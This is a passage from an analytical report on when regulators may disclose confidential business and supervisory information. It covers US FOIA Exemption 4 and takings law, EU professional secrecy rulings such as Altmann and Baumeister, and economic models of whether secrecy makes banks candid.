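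The lower courts disagree about whether the assurance is necessary. Some have assumed it is, and several have accepted an implied one. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., treat it as one relevant factor. In August 2026 one of them, Judge Mehta, considered documents that Tyson Foods had given the Agriculture Department while seeking approval for a "climate friendly" beef label. He noted in *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (LAW.co, 2026) that courts in the district have not required an assurance when a firm submits information voluntarily.

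Courts have been much more consistent when an agency warned firms that it would disclose what they sent, generally holding that the information was not confidential. An agency that wants to be able to publish safety data later can therefore make this much easier by putting a clear disclosure notice on the form firms submit. If it promises secrecy or says nothing, the data may be very hard to release.

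### The harm requirement that Congress added

The 2016 amendments require an agency to foresee harm to a protected interest before it withholds information, unless a law prohibits disclosure. This requirement was in force by the 2019 decision but came too late to apply to the newspaper's request. In a court brief, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) called the requirement the centrepiece of the amendments and quoted a sponsor's complaint about a "culture of government secrecy".

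For Exemption 4, the effect depends on which interest the exemption protects. In 2019, a federal trial judge in northern California decided that the interest is privacy itself. Disclosing a private document always destroys its privacy, so on this reading the agency has nothing further to prove. *Foreseeable Harm*, a set of training slides (Pollack and Singh, 2023), describes the Justice Department as taking a similar position, that harm is already part of the Exemption 4 test, but questions whether it is that easy.

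The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a different view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), where a journalist wanted records about a drug approval. It held that the exemption protects a firm's commercial or financial interests, so an agency can withhold records only if it foresees harm to those interests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* describes the result as a return to the competitive harm test without the word "substantial". *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review essay, welcomes two recent appeals court rulings that limit the 2019 decision. The essay says that decision made it easier for firms to hide damaging information.

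The Second Circuit's reading is more convincing because, under the California reading, the requirement Congress added in 2016 never changes the outcome of an Exemption 4 case. But the California judge reasonably worried that a strict harm requirement would revive the test the Supreme Court had just rejected.

Trial judges in Washington also ask about harm to the firm's business, and some then ask whether that harm would dissuade others from giving the government similar information. Agencies can therefore still argue that disclosure would make companies less candid, but judges want the argument tied to particular records. In 2022 one judge found that concern reasonable but still refused to rule for the agency because it had described the harm too vaguely.

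In a 2024 case about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, a trial judge said that the government doesn't have to predict every possible harm from disclosure in detail (Blutstein, *Court opinion issued Oct. 21, 2024*, 2024). The Sixth Circuit reversed part of that judgment in May 2026 and found that only some of the disputed documents were commercial or financial (State Bar of Michigan, *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth*, 2026).

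Judge Mehta found Tyson's evidence specific enough. A senior executive swore that rivals could use the documents to reverse-engineer the company's low-emission beef programme without paying to develop their own. Tyson had settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing not to make certain climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. The judge still found foreseeable harm, because the company could use the work later. He didn't decide whether damage to Tyson's reputation would count, or whether disclosure would discourage other firms from sharing information with the department.

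The government did worse in the tobacco case. The eight growers who objected had sent unsworn letters, which the judge treated as hearsay. Five growers filed sworn statements during the lawsuit but didn't explain how disclosure would hurt them. In July 2025 the judge declined to rule for either side on most of the records and asked for further argument on whether the buyers' wish for secrecy could count when the growers had supplied the information. A firm that objects after receiving a notice under Executive Order 12600 therefore also needs a witness who will swear to how the firm guards the information and how its release would hurt the firm.

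*Foreseeable Harm* (Holzerland and Mulvey, 2023) sets out the 2016 text of FOIA, under which an agency need not show harm if disclosure is "prohibited by law". An agency might argue that this exception covers everything in Exemption 4, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release of all such information. That argument is circular, because the Act forbids only disclosures that no law authorises, and FOIA may authorise a disclosure precisely because the agency cannot foresee harm.

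Judges have mostly avoided this question. The trial court in *Seife* found that release would cause harm, so it didn't have to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act applied. The 2019 decision makes it harder to defend the old view that the two laws cover the same information, because it widened Exemption 4 without changing the Trade Secrets Act. In 1984 the Seventh Circuit had already suggested that the Act protects only a narrower group of secrets whose disclosure could devastate their owner.

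### A safety test report, step by step

Suppose a company that makes home batteries finds that one model can catch fire if it charges in freezing weather. The company reports this to a federal agency that has no secrecy statute of its own. The report contains the chemical recipe for the cells, the results of the fire tests and the number of units sold. A journalist requests the report under FOIA.

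The agency notifies the company, which objects. An executive swears that only a dozen employees can open the report and explains how rivals could use it. The agency then has to go through the report part by part, because FOIA requires it to release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

The recipe is probably a trade secret. Since 1983, the D.C. Circuit has limited that term under FOIA to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. The fire results probably don't qualify, because they show how the finished battery behaves. The court refused to treat reports of bad reactions to artificial eye lenses as trade secrets, and later did the same for facts about how airbags perform.

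The Tyson case shows how a firm might stretch the definition of a trade secret. The environmental group argued that Tyson's emissions figures only assessed the climate impact of its beef. Judge Mehta ruled that the figures were trade secrets because Tyson couldn't make its climate-friendly product without them. The battery company could try the same argument if it used the fire test to decide which cells to sell. Its case would be weak if it had only tested a few finished batteries once.

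Exemption 4 covers information that isn't a trade secret only if it is commercial or financial. The sales figures clearly are, and courts have usually treated a manufacturer's safety data as commercial too. But in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that information is commercial only if it is made to be bought and sold or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

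That case concerned workforce reports from federal contractors, much like those Chrysler fought over in the 1970s. The Labor Department had withheld 16,755 reports because 4,141 contractors objected. A security company argued that a rival could work out its capacity from its number of guards. The court found that the reports didn't by themselves reveal the company's output or profits, because they left out the guards' wages, schedules and work locations. It upheld the order to release them. If the battery report included a table of laboratory staff by job category, a western court might well order the agency to release that page even if the agency withheld the rest.

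The agency must also have obtained the information from a person outside the federal government. Results from tests the company ran itself easily meet this requirement. If the agency bought a battery and burned it in its own laboratory, the company would have a much weaker case for protection. In 1969 a federal court in New York ruled that the government's test results on hearing aids were not "obtained from a person", because federal staff had produced them with federal equipment.

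Other courts have read the exemption more broadly, in firms' favor. The Ninth Circuit applied it to government inspectors' measurements of raisins at a plant. In the Boeing 737 MAX records case, the courts let an agency withhold its own comments because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. A government AI evaluator that ran its own tests on a developer's model could find precedent both for and against withholding the results.

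If the company had attached its lawyers' advice about the fires, the exemption's separate protection for "privileged" information might cover it. A federal court in Missouri accepted in 1996 that a company hadn't lost its privilege by giving such documents to an agency. But when a private plaintiff demands the documents in a lawsuit, most appeals courts hold that the company gave up its privilege by sharing them with the agency, as happened to Qwest.

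The three tests for "confidential" give different answers for the remaining item, the fire results. Under the 1974 test, the agency would struggle to show that publishing a required report would make it harder to get information in the future, since it could order the next company to report too. Any customers the company might lose through embarrassing publicity wouldn't count, because the D.C. Circuit considered only harm from competitors using the information. The company would need to show, for example, that the results would save its rivals the expense of their own tests.

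Even in 1974, a volunteered report had a better chance of being withheld than a required one, because companies might stop volunteering reports if agencies published them. From 1992, agencies no longer had to prove that risk. Since 2019, even a required report is confidential if the company keeps it private, though it is still unsettled whether the agency must also have assured the company that it would keep the report private.

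| Test | Agency required the report | Company volunteered the report |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Fire results probably released, unless rivals could profit from them | Withheld if the agency shows that release would discourage future reports |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Same as 1974 | Withheld if the company customarily keeps such reports private |
| *Argus Leader* (2019), privacy alone | Withheld if the company keeps the report private, and possibly only with an assurance | Same, though courts in Washington don't require an assurance |
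| *Argus Leader* plus harm to the firm's business | Depends on the harm that the agency can show | Depends on the harm that the agency can show |

The last row describes the law in New York and the usual approach of trial judges in Washington. In those courts, much depends on whether the judge counts sales lost to bad publicity as harm. If so, the agency can withhold almost any alarming safety result, and its case for secrecy gets stronger as the results get more alarming. If only a rival's use of the data counts, the journalist may get the fire results from a required report, much as in 1974. Judge Mehta left that question open in the Tyson case, and the Second Circuit's phrase "commercial or financial" interests could support either answer.

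If the agency withholds the results, the journalist can sue under FOIA, and the agency must prove that the exemption applies. If the agency decides to release them, the company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court will review whether the decision was lawful based on the record the agency had before it. According to the Department of Justice's guide to these reverse-FOIA suits, an agency usually argues either that no exemption applies or that it has chosen to disclose exempt information. Because of the Trade Secrets Act, the second defence also requires legal authority for the disclosure.

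### When disclosure takes property

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by passing a statute that requires publication. But the Fifth Amendment still applies, and it forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered when disclosing a firm's secrets counts as such a taking.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law to let the agency disclose much of this data to the public. The agency could also use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, in some cases in return for payment by the competitor. Monsanto argued that disclosing and using its data in these ways took its property.

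The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Much of their value lies in the owner's power to exclude others, which disclosure destroys. But whether a disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, and what it could reasonably expect had changed twice.

From October 1972 through September 1978, the pesticide law required the agency to keep data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret and the agency agreed. Monsanto relied on that guarantee, so disclosing those trade secrets could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and chose to submit it anyway in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so it had no claim for data from that period.

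Before 1972, it was not clear from the pesticide law whether the government would keep companies' data confidential. Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which had been in force throughout. The Court replied that the Act is a criminal statute that punishes employees for unauthorised disclosures but doesn't guarantee confidentiality to the companies that submit data. Without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably assume that the government would never disclose its data. A firm that wants a constitutional claim to secrecy therefore needs something more definite than the Trade Secrets Act.

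Even a successful claim would not have kept the data secret, because Monsanto could not get an injunction against the disclosure. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for a public purpose, and Monsanto could seek that payment afterwards in a separate court. This is much weaker protection than a reverse-FOIA suit for a company whose formula is worth more than any compensation it is likely to win.

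A legislature can therefore require firms to submit secrets that the government will publish, as long as it announces this in advance and the firms get something in return. The Court limited that principle in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers who had to give part of their crop to the government. It held that being allowed to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A law that made firms publish their secrets before selling a product would be easiest to defend if the secrets concerned the product's hazards.

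## How do EU professional secrecy rules bind regulators?

Like the United States, the European Union has professional secrecy rules that bind regulators and separate laws, some of them national, that give people access to official documents. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interprets the secrecy rules. Most of its leading cases on financial supervision began with people who had lost money in a failed firm and wanted to see the supervisor's file on it.

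### The treaty and the directives

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) forbids members of EU institutions and committees, and all EU officials and staff, from disclosing information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy", even after they leave their posts. The article doesn't define this kind of information, but it gives information about firms, their business relations and their costs as examples. It doesn't bind people who work for national regulators, such as BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor.

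EU directives set the rules for national regulators, and each member state has to write them into its own law. *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities* (Smits and Badenhoop, 2019) compares the secrecy articles in the directives on banks, investment services and insurance. All three directives cover everyone who works or has worked for the supervisor, as well as the outside auditors and experts it uses. The US Trade Secrets Act, by contrast, doesn't list ordinary contractors.

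A supervisor may publish confidential information in summary or aggregate form if nobody can identify an individual firm from it. It could publish the average loan losses of 40 banks, for example. An average for two banks would let each of them work out the other's figure.

The directives also let supervisors share confidential information with many other authorities. A bank supervisor may share it with other supervisors, central banks, deposit insurance schemes and certain clearing houses, among others. It may share information with supervisors outside the EU only if they have equivalent secrecy rules. Under the 2004 directive on investment services, which governed several of the main court cases, an authority that received confidential information could use it only for its official functions unless the sender agreed to another use. A supervisor sending information abroad could also forbid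 the recipient to disclose it without permission.

The main exceptions to secrecy that can help people outside government are for criminal cases and insolvencies. According to *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022), the banking directive also preserves the European Parliament's powers of investigation, and people who break the secrecy rules in bank resolution (the procedure for dealing with a failing bank) face civil liability.

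The three secrecy articles differ in small ways that can decide a case. Only the current investment services directive makes an exception for tax law. The insolvency exception protects information about all third parties when an investment firm fails, but only about those who tried to rescue the firm when a bank or insurer fails. Smits and Badenhoop see no good reason for these differences and propose a single EU regulation for all financial supervisors. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, has to follow the banking directive as each country has written it into national law, so its secrecy duties can vary with the bank's home country.

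### Secrecy for a convicted fraud

The insolvency exception grew out of a dispute over a small Dutch bank. In the early 1980s the town of Hillegom lost 600,000 guilders it had deposited there. The town considered suing the Dutch central bank for poor supervision and wanted to question Hillenius, the accountant who had supervised the failed bank, but he refused to answer some questions. In 1985 the Court of Justice ruled that professional secrecy covered testimony in civil cases. But the directive then in force allowed exceptions under national law, so a Dutch court had to weigh the need for the truth against the need for confidentiality. EU legislators later added an express exception for failed banks.

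The Court read a similar exception narrowly in *Altmann and Others* (2014). Phoenix, a German investment firm, had defrauded about 30,000 investors of €600 million before it collapsed in 2005, and two of its former executives went to prison. In 2012 a group of investors asked BaFin for its documents on Phoenix under Germany's freedom of information law. BaFin released many of them but withheld others, including a special audit report by Ernst & Young from March 2002.

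A court in Frankfurt thought that a firm built on fraud had no legitimate interest in keeping its secrets. The Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because the directive listed every exception and had none for fraudulent firms. The criminal law exception didn't seem to apply, since the investors made their request after the executives' convictions. To use the insolvency exception, they had to meet three conditions:

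- the information doesn't concern third parties
- its disclosure takes place in civil or commercial proceedings
- those proceedings require it

A freedom of information request is an administrative procedure, so the investors appeared to fail the second condition.

The Court justified this strictness with a version of the candor argument. It said that effective supervision requires both firms and supervisors to be sure that confidential information will stay confidential, because otherwise the information won't flow smoothly. It cited no evidence about how firms behave. The passage it relied on from the directive's preamble concerns information exchange between authorities, and the same directive let supervisors obtain any document and question anyone. The argument is stronger for foreign supervisors, who might be reluctant to share information that the recipient could publish.

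In a later case, Advocate General Bobek, whose role was to give the Court's judges a non-binding opinion, doubted the broader claim. Smits and Badenhoop report that he pointed to past and parallel EU rules that had sometimes been less restrictive, apparently without supervision collapsing. That is a fair point, though a supervisor could be learning less from firms without outsiders noticing.

### The *Baumeister* test

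Ewald Baumeister had also lost money in Phoenix and asked BaFin for much the same documents. His case raised the more basic question of whether everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. Another advocate general, Bot, thought it should be, including the supervisor's own statements and policy documents, and warned of a "financial catastrophe" if secrecy were not strict.

In *Baumeister* (2018), a panel of 15 judges of the Court of Justice disagreed. The secrecy article repeatedly referred to "confidential information" and not simply to "information", so the judges inferred that supervisors must also hold information that isn't confidential. They defined confidential information with a two-part test:

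- it is not public
- its disclosure would probably harm the person who provided it, a third party, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system

Information must meet both parts of the test, but any one of the three harms satisfies the second. A supervisor can therefore withhold a document whose release would embarrass nobody but would make supervision less effective. The German judges also asked whether a supervisor may presume that a firm's business information is secret until someone shows otherwise. The Court didn't answer that directly, so how much proof of harm a supervisor needs remains open to argument.

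The supervisor has to apply the test as things stand when someone asks for the information, regardless of how it classified the information when the firm supplied it. The Court also held, drawing on its earlier case law, that a supervisor should normally treat a business secret as historical and no longer confidential once it is at least five years old. Whoever wants to keep it secret then has to show that it is still an essential part of their commercial position, or of a third party's. A price list that old will rarely qualify, but the formula behind a firm's trading software might.

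The five-year rule applies only to information whose secrecy depends on its commercial value, so it doesn't cover a supervisor's methods and strategy. For example, BaFin can keep secret the signs it uses to pick firms for surprise inspections, even if it has used the same ones for ten years.

In 2014, investors like those in *Altmann* needed an exception to the secrecy rules, and none seemed to fit. After *Baumeister* in 2018, they could argue that they didn't need one because most of a 2002 audit report was no longer confidential.

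But the directive doesn't give anyone a right to see a document. Baumeister's claim came from German freedom of information law, and the Court said that member states may protect a supervisor's entire file. The directive sets only a minimum level of secrecy. Smits and Badenhoop object that this lets countries treat the same kind of file differently. The process was also slow. In 2008, a Frankfurt court ordered BaFin to release most of the documents, and ten years later the Court of Justice sent the case back for German judges to apply the new test.

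The judgment concerned investment firms, but the Court soon cited it in a case about a bank. Smits and Badenhoop conclude that the test should also apply to banks and insurers. According to *Handle with Care* (2019), a legal commentary, the judgment has implications beyond finance. Other EU laws have their own confidentiality articles, such as Article 78 of the AI Act, and courts would have to decide how far the test applies to them.

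### People who need the file

On the same day in September 2018, the Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which people had a particular reason to see information that was still confidential. It summarised both rulings in a press release, *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018).

Enzo Buccioni had an account at an Italian bank that went into compulsory liquidation in 2012. He had more than the €100,000 that deposit insurance covered, so he got only part of his money back. In 2015 he asked the Bank of Italy for documents about its supervision of the bank, to help him decide whether to sue both institutions. The Bank of Italy refused to release some of the documents.

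The banking directive allows disclosure of a failed bank's confidential information "in civil or commercial proceedings", but Buccioni hadn't started any. Advocate General Bobek warned against requiring a pending lawsuit. Many member states don't let claimants demand documents before they sue, so people would have to file a lawsuit to find out whether they had grounds for a claim.

The Court agreed that someone directly affected by a bank's liquidation can ask the supervisor for confidential information before suing. But the applicant must say what the lawsuit would be about and offer "precise and consistent evidence" that the information is relevant to it. The supervisor, and then the national courts, must weigh the applicant's interest against the need for secrecy before disclosing each piece of information. Smits and Badenhoop doubt that many depositors will pass this test, because they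 rarely know anything about how their bank worked.

The other case, *UBS Europe*, came from Luxembourg. In 2010 the country's financial supervisor declared a company director, whom the Court calls Mr DV, no longer trustworthy, and he had to resign. The supervisor based its decision partly on his role in setting up Luxalpha, a company allegedly involved in Bernard Madoff's fraud. To defend himself, he wanted documents the supervisor had collected about Luxalpha and its depositary bank, UBS.

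He couldn't rely on the exception for criminal cases, because the Court of Justice limited it to proceedings and penalties under national criminal law, and his removal was an administrative measure. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to a defence. If a supervisor refuses to show someone documents from outside his own file, a national court must check whether they are objectively connected to the complaints upheld against him. If they are, the court must weigh his interest in seeing each document against the interest in keeping it secret.

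This weakens the Court's statement in *Altmann* that the directive lists every exception. None of the listed exceptions covered Mr DV, yet he might get the documents because the Charter ranks above a directive. So EU legislators can't promise firms that a supervisor will always withhold their information from a person the supervisor penalises.

### Newer cases against the European Central Bank

Many of the more recent disputes concern the ECB, which has its own rules on public access to its documents. Those rules include an exception for information that other EU law protects as confidential, and the ECB uses this exception to apply the professional secrecy rules.

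After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the authorities sold it to Santander for €1 in June 2017. A former shareholder later asked the ECB for documents including the bank's daily deposit balances, and the ECB refused. According to the General Court's judgment in *Aeris Invest Sàrl v European Central Bank* (2021), the ECB argued that disclosure could harm the whole banking system, since banks could no longer be sure that what they told the ECB would stay confidential. It also said that secrecy continues after a bank's resolution.

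The General Court, the EU's lower court, considered a similar request in *MeSoFa Vermögensverwaltungs AG v European Central Bank* (2024). Sberbank Europe had owned nearly all of a Slovenian bank whose customers withdrew their deposits after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The ECB published a redacted version of its assessment that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and the former owner requested the full text.

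The judges held that the ECB could treat this as two separate requests. A bank may ask to see its own supervisory file, but not another bank's, even if it used to own that bank. Anyone may ask for public access to ECB documents, but the ECB doesn't have to consider why a particular person wants them. The General Court relied partly on a 2023 Court of Justice ruling against the former Banco Popular shareholder, under which the ECB can disregard a requester's need for documents in a lawsuit. Buccioni's plans to sue helped him because he could invoke the insolvency exception, but they would have been irrelevant to a request for public access.

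The ECB has also lost some of these cases. In September 2022 the General Court found that the ECB had wrongly presumed that documents about Banca Carige, an Italian bank, were confidential, and had not properly explained the risk of harm, as MLex reported in *ECB loses Banca Carige access-to-documents case at EU court* (2022). The ECB could still appeal. In 2023 the same court annulled the ECB's refusal to let Satabank, a Maltese bank, see its own file, according to EU Law Live's *General Court annuls European Central Bank’s decision rejecting request for access*. The ECB had refused because Satabank was not the subject of any relevant proceedings, but it had not considered whether the bank's request was also a request for public access.

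### When openness is the starting point

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public the widest possible access to documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It also applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for sale across the EU. These institutions must release a document unless an exception lets them refuse, whereas the financial directives forbid supervisors to disclose confidential information unless an exception applies. An institution that refuses generally has to explain how release would cause specific harm, but for some categories of document it may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality.

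Drug companies tried to establish that this presumption gave them a right to secrecy. After the EMA approved a medicine made by PTC Therapeutics, another pharmaceutical company asked it for a report on one of PTC's clinical studies. The EMA decided to release the report with some passages blacked out, but PTC wanted all of it kept secret. MSD brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

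Both companies lost in January 2020, when the Court of Justice held that the presumption is optional for the agency, which can always examine a document passage by passage instead. According to the Court's press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages it wants to protect, explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, and show how disclosure would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A general warning that a rival might misuse the data isn't enough.

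A company has to do this before the agency decides. The judges assess the decision on the information the agency had at the time, so witness statements that arrived later didn't help. US courts apply a similar rule when firms sue to block a FOIA release.

The companies also argued that releasing the reports would disrupt future decisions on generic copies of their medicines. The exception for ongoing decisions didn't cover this, since the EMA had already decided on the companies' own applications, and any generic application would be a separate procedure.

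The European Medicines Agency welcomed the rulings as confirmation that transparency must be the rule and exceptions must be narrow. The think tank cep is more critical, and says in *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* that the Court recognised the risk of misuse but didn't do enough about it. This worry is reasonable given who requested the documents in PTC's case, because a competitor can learn from a study it didn't pay for. But the rulings don't prevent a company from protecting a valuable passage if it explains in time how disclosure would cause harm, and the EMA had already removed some passages itself.

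The different starting points make some sense. A drug maker has to submit its studies to get a product approved, whereas some of what a bank supervisor wants to know isn't in any required report.

### One seven-year-old letter

Suppose BaFin wrote to a small German bank seven years ago. The letter listed the profit margins on the bank's largest business loans, criticised the bank for setting aside too little money against bad loans, and explained how BaFin would choose which loan files to check next. The bank is still open, and none of the letter's contents have become public. A journalist now asks BaFin for the letter under German freedom of information law.

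If German courts apply the *Baumeister* test to banks, the journalist has a good chance of getting the margins. They are more than five years old, so the bank would have to show that they are still essential to its own or its borrowers' commercial position. BaFin can probably withhold the explanation of how it picks loan files, at least if it still uses the same method.

The criticism is the hardest part to predict. A shortfall from seven years ago is unlikely to frighten depositors today, unless the bank never fixed it. But BaFin could argue that its staff would write less bluntly if their letters became public, and that this would harm the supervisory system. The five-year rule doesn't affect that argument, because it only concerns commercial value. A German judge would have to decide how convincing the argument is for this letter.

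If the OCC had written the same letter to an American bank, the whole letter would be confidential supervisory information (CSI), and the agency could probably withhold even the old margins. US law has no five-year presumption for such letters, and under the OCC's August 2026 proposal the journalist would still have to wait until the letter was 25 years old.

Other people could want the letter too, and the American rules are not always the stricter ones.

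| Who wants the letter | BaFin's letter | OCC's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Probably gets the old margins, and possibly the criticism | Probably gets nothing |
| Customer suing the bank while it is still open | Can't use the insolvency exception, so gets at most what the journalist gets | Can get the purely factual parts, and the opinions if a court finds the need strong enough |
| Depositor planning to sue after the bank has failed | Can also seek the confidential parts, with precise evidence that they are relevant | Can get the facts once a lawsuit begins, and the opinions if a court finds the need strong enough |
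| The bank, which wants to publish its own copy | The directive's secrecy article doesn't expressly forbid this, though other rules may | Needs the OCC's permission |

The two systems differ most for the customer, because the directive's exception for civil lawsuits applies only once the bank is insolvent, while the American privilege works the same way before and after a bank fails. A German customer may do better to demand the letter from the bank itself, if national court procedure allows it.

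## Why might secrecy make firms more candid, and when would it fail to?

American bank regulators and the EU's Court of Justice both defend secrecy with the candor argument, that firms tell inspectors more when what they say will stay secret. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) quotes a typical version from 1999, when the vice chairman of the FDIC told Congress that banks need to know supervisors will hold their information "in the strictest confidence". Economists have since modeled the argument. The argument can hold, but it depends on several assumptions that its defenders rarely mention.

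### From bad news to the examiner's desk

An examiner's duty of secrecy can't make a bank's managers disclose problems they haven't heard about. A loan officer might suspect that a group of property developers will never repay their loans, but be too afraid of the boss to say so, and the examiner's secrecy doesn't remove that fear. According to ProMarket's *Fear of Punishment Distorts Bank Financial Reporting* (2022), employees rarely tell management about problems that aren't severe, partly because managers who know of a problem and don't tell the regulator may be in worse trouble later.

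Secrecy also helps only if the examiner has no easier way to find out what the bank knows. If the loan files already show missed payments, the examiner learns little when the bank admits to them, and the bank would gain little by keeping quiet.

For secrecy to make a bank more candid, the bank must also be worried mainly about outsiders. Secrecy keeps news of bad loans from depositors and plaintiffs, but not from the supervisor, who may respond with a worse rating or an expensive order. A bank that mostly fears the supervisor has the same reason to hide bad loans whether or not anyone else will hear of them.

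The bank also has to believe the promise of secrecy, even though American judges can override the bank examination privilege. Finally, the supervisor has to be able to act on what the bank discloses without revealing it, which is difficult because investors notice when a bank suddenly stops paying dividends.

### Why a ban on examiners isn't enough

Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, modelled how disclosure discourages troubled banks from cooperating with their supervisors. Prescott also concluded that merely letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same effect as requiring supervisors to publish them. If five banks have different ratings, from one (best) to five, and none publishes, investors treat each as an average bank with a rating of three. The best bank therefore publishes its rating to show that it is better than average.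 The other four now have an average of 3.5, which gives the bank rated two a reason to publish as well. The banks rated three and then four publish for the same reason, and investors can work out the last bank's rating even if it stays silent.

This unravelling happens only if banks can't forge ratings and investors know every bank has one. Both are true of American bank examinations. The risk of unravelling explains why US regulators forbid banks to reveal even good ratings. The EU's banking directive may have a gap here, because its secrecy article doesn't expressly stop a bank from publishing its supervisor's letter.

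Prescott's case is about routine examinations. In 2009 American supervisors put the 19 largest banks through a stress test, an estimate of whether they could survive a severe recession, and published the results. Prescott and Slivinski think publishing was right, because the test was meant to reassure investors and couldn't have done so if the results were secret.

The economists Mehran and Spatt object in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) that Prescott considers the drawbacks of disclosure but none of its benefits. Investors who knew a bank's rating could press it to fix its problems. If that pressure is valuable, they argue, the answer is to publish more and punish bankers more heavily for withholding the truth. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* describes work by Goldstein and Sapra, who think publishing stress test results could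 discourage banks from taking excessive risks but also tempt them to game the test.

### Why honesty costs leniency

Prescott's model assumes that the supervisor's response to a weak bank also stays secret. Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, drops that assumption. After a stress test, investors can usually see which banks the regulator has ordered to cut dividends or raise capital (money from shareholders that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything).

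Each bank in Berlin's model is either strong or weak, and only the bank knows which. A strong bank manages its investments carefully even if it has borrowed all the money. A weak bank is careful only if its shareholders have enough of their own money at stake. This capital costs more than borrowing, so ideally only weak banks would have to raise it. But a weak bank wants to pass for a strong one, because it would then avoid that cost and borrow more cheaply.

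The regulator asks each bank about its condition and checks every bank that says it is strong. The check exposes a lie with probability m, and otherwise the regulator learns nothing. Let p_l be the probability that a bank avoids the capital requirement if it says it is weak, and p_h the probability if it says it is strong.

A weak bank that tells the truth escapes with probability p_l. If it lies, it escapes only if the check fails, which has probability 1 − m, and the regulator then lets it off as it would a strong bank, which has probability p_h. The worst penalty for lying is the same capital requirement that an honest weak bank might face anyway, so the bank simply picks the better chance of escape. It tells the truth only if

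p_l ≥ (1 − m) × p_h

If m is 0.6 and strong banks always escape, so that p_h is 1, then p_l must be at least 0.4. The regulator has to let 40 of every 100 weak banks operate without the capital they need, even though it knows they are weak. Secrecy alone can't make weak banks honest, because an order to raise capital would both cost them money and reveal their condition. Berlin uses the probability to represent a softer policy, such as giving a bank more time to raise capital than the regulator would like, rather than a literal lottery.

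The regulator has to promise leniency and keep that promise after hearing the bad news, when it would prefer to break it. Leniency also raises borrowing costs for strong banks, because investors know that some of the banks operating without capital are weak and charge all of them more.

If a regulator publishes everything it learns, a weak bank that confesses will certainly have to raise capital, so every weak bank claims to be strong. When a check fails, the regulator can't tell whether the bank is lying, so it makes the bank raise capital to be safe, even if it is strong. With 100 strong banks, 100 weak ones and m = 0.6, the two policies compare as follows.

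| | Secrecy with leniency | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak banks operating without capital | 40 | 0 |
| Strong banks raising capital they don't need | 0 | 40 |
| Banks the regulator has to check | 100 | 200 |

Which policy is better depends on the costs. Suppose each weak bank without capital causes an expected loss of $18 million, raising capital costs a bank $6 million, and a check costs $1 million. Leaving out costs that the two policies share, secrecy costs 40 × $18 million, or $720 million. Under disclosure, the checks fail for 80 banks, 40 of each kind, and all of them have to raise capital, which costs $480 million. The 100 extra checks bring the total to $580 million, so disclosure costs less than secrecy.

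If m rises to 0.9, only ten weak banks need leniency, so secrecy costs $180 million. Disclosure costs $120 million for the 20 banks whose checks fail, plus the same $100 million for extra checks, so secrecy is $40 million cheaper. Better checks reduce mistakes under both policies, but secrecy still saves the same amount by not having to check banks that confess. This is why Berlin predicts that disclosure is more likely to be best when the regulator's own model is poor.

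That conclusion is awkward for the candor argument, because a regulator with a poor model would seem to need the bank's honesty most. In Berlin's model it does, but it also has to give up the most to get that honesty. In the formula that compares the two policies, secrecy's only net advantage is that it saves on checks. If checks were free, disclosure would be better whenever they were imperfect. This assumes that weak banks without capital do enough damage to justify making every unidentified bank raise capital. If they do less damage, secrecy is always better.

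A regulator can uncover information that banks hide by monitoring them more closely, but banks may respond by producing less information. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) find both effects in *Regulating a Model*, which studies a bank that can build several risk models and choose which ones to show its regulator.

A supervisor may not always get the best results from a bank by being frank. *Optimal Communication in Banking Supervision* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) models a supervisor that speaks first and later approves or rejects the bank's investments. In this model, the supervisor does best by being somewhat unclear, because the uncertainty leads the bank to act on its own information.

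### What if lying were expensive?

In Berlin's model, the harshest penalty the regulator can impose on a firm that lies is to make it raise the capital it should have had already. Berlin defends this limit by saying that a regulator who cares about the economy would find it hard to impose a hugely wasteful punishment for a misleading statement. But the penalty may not need to be huge to deter lying.

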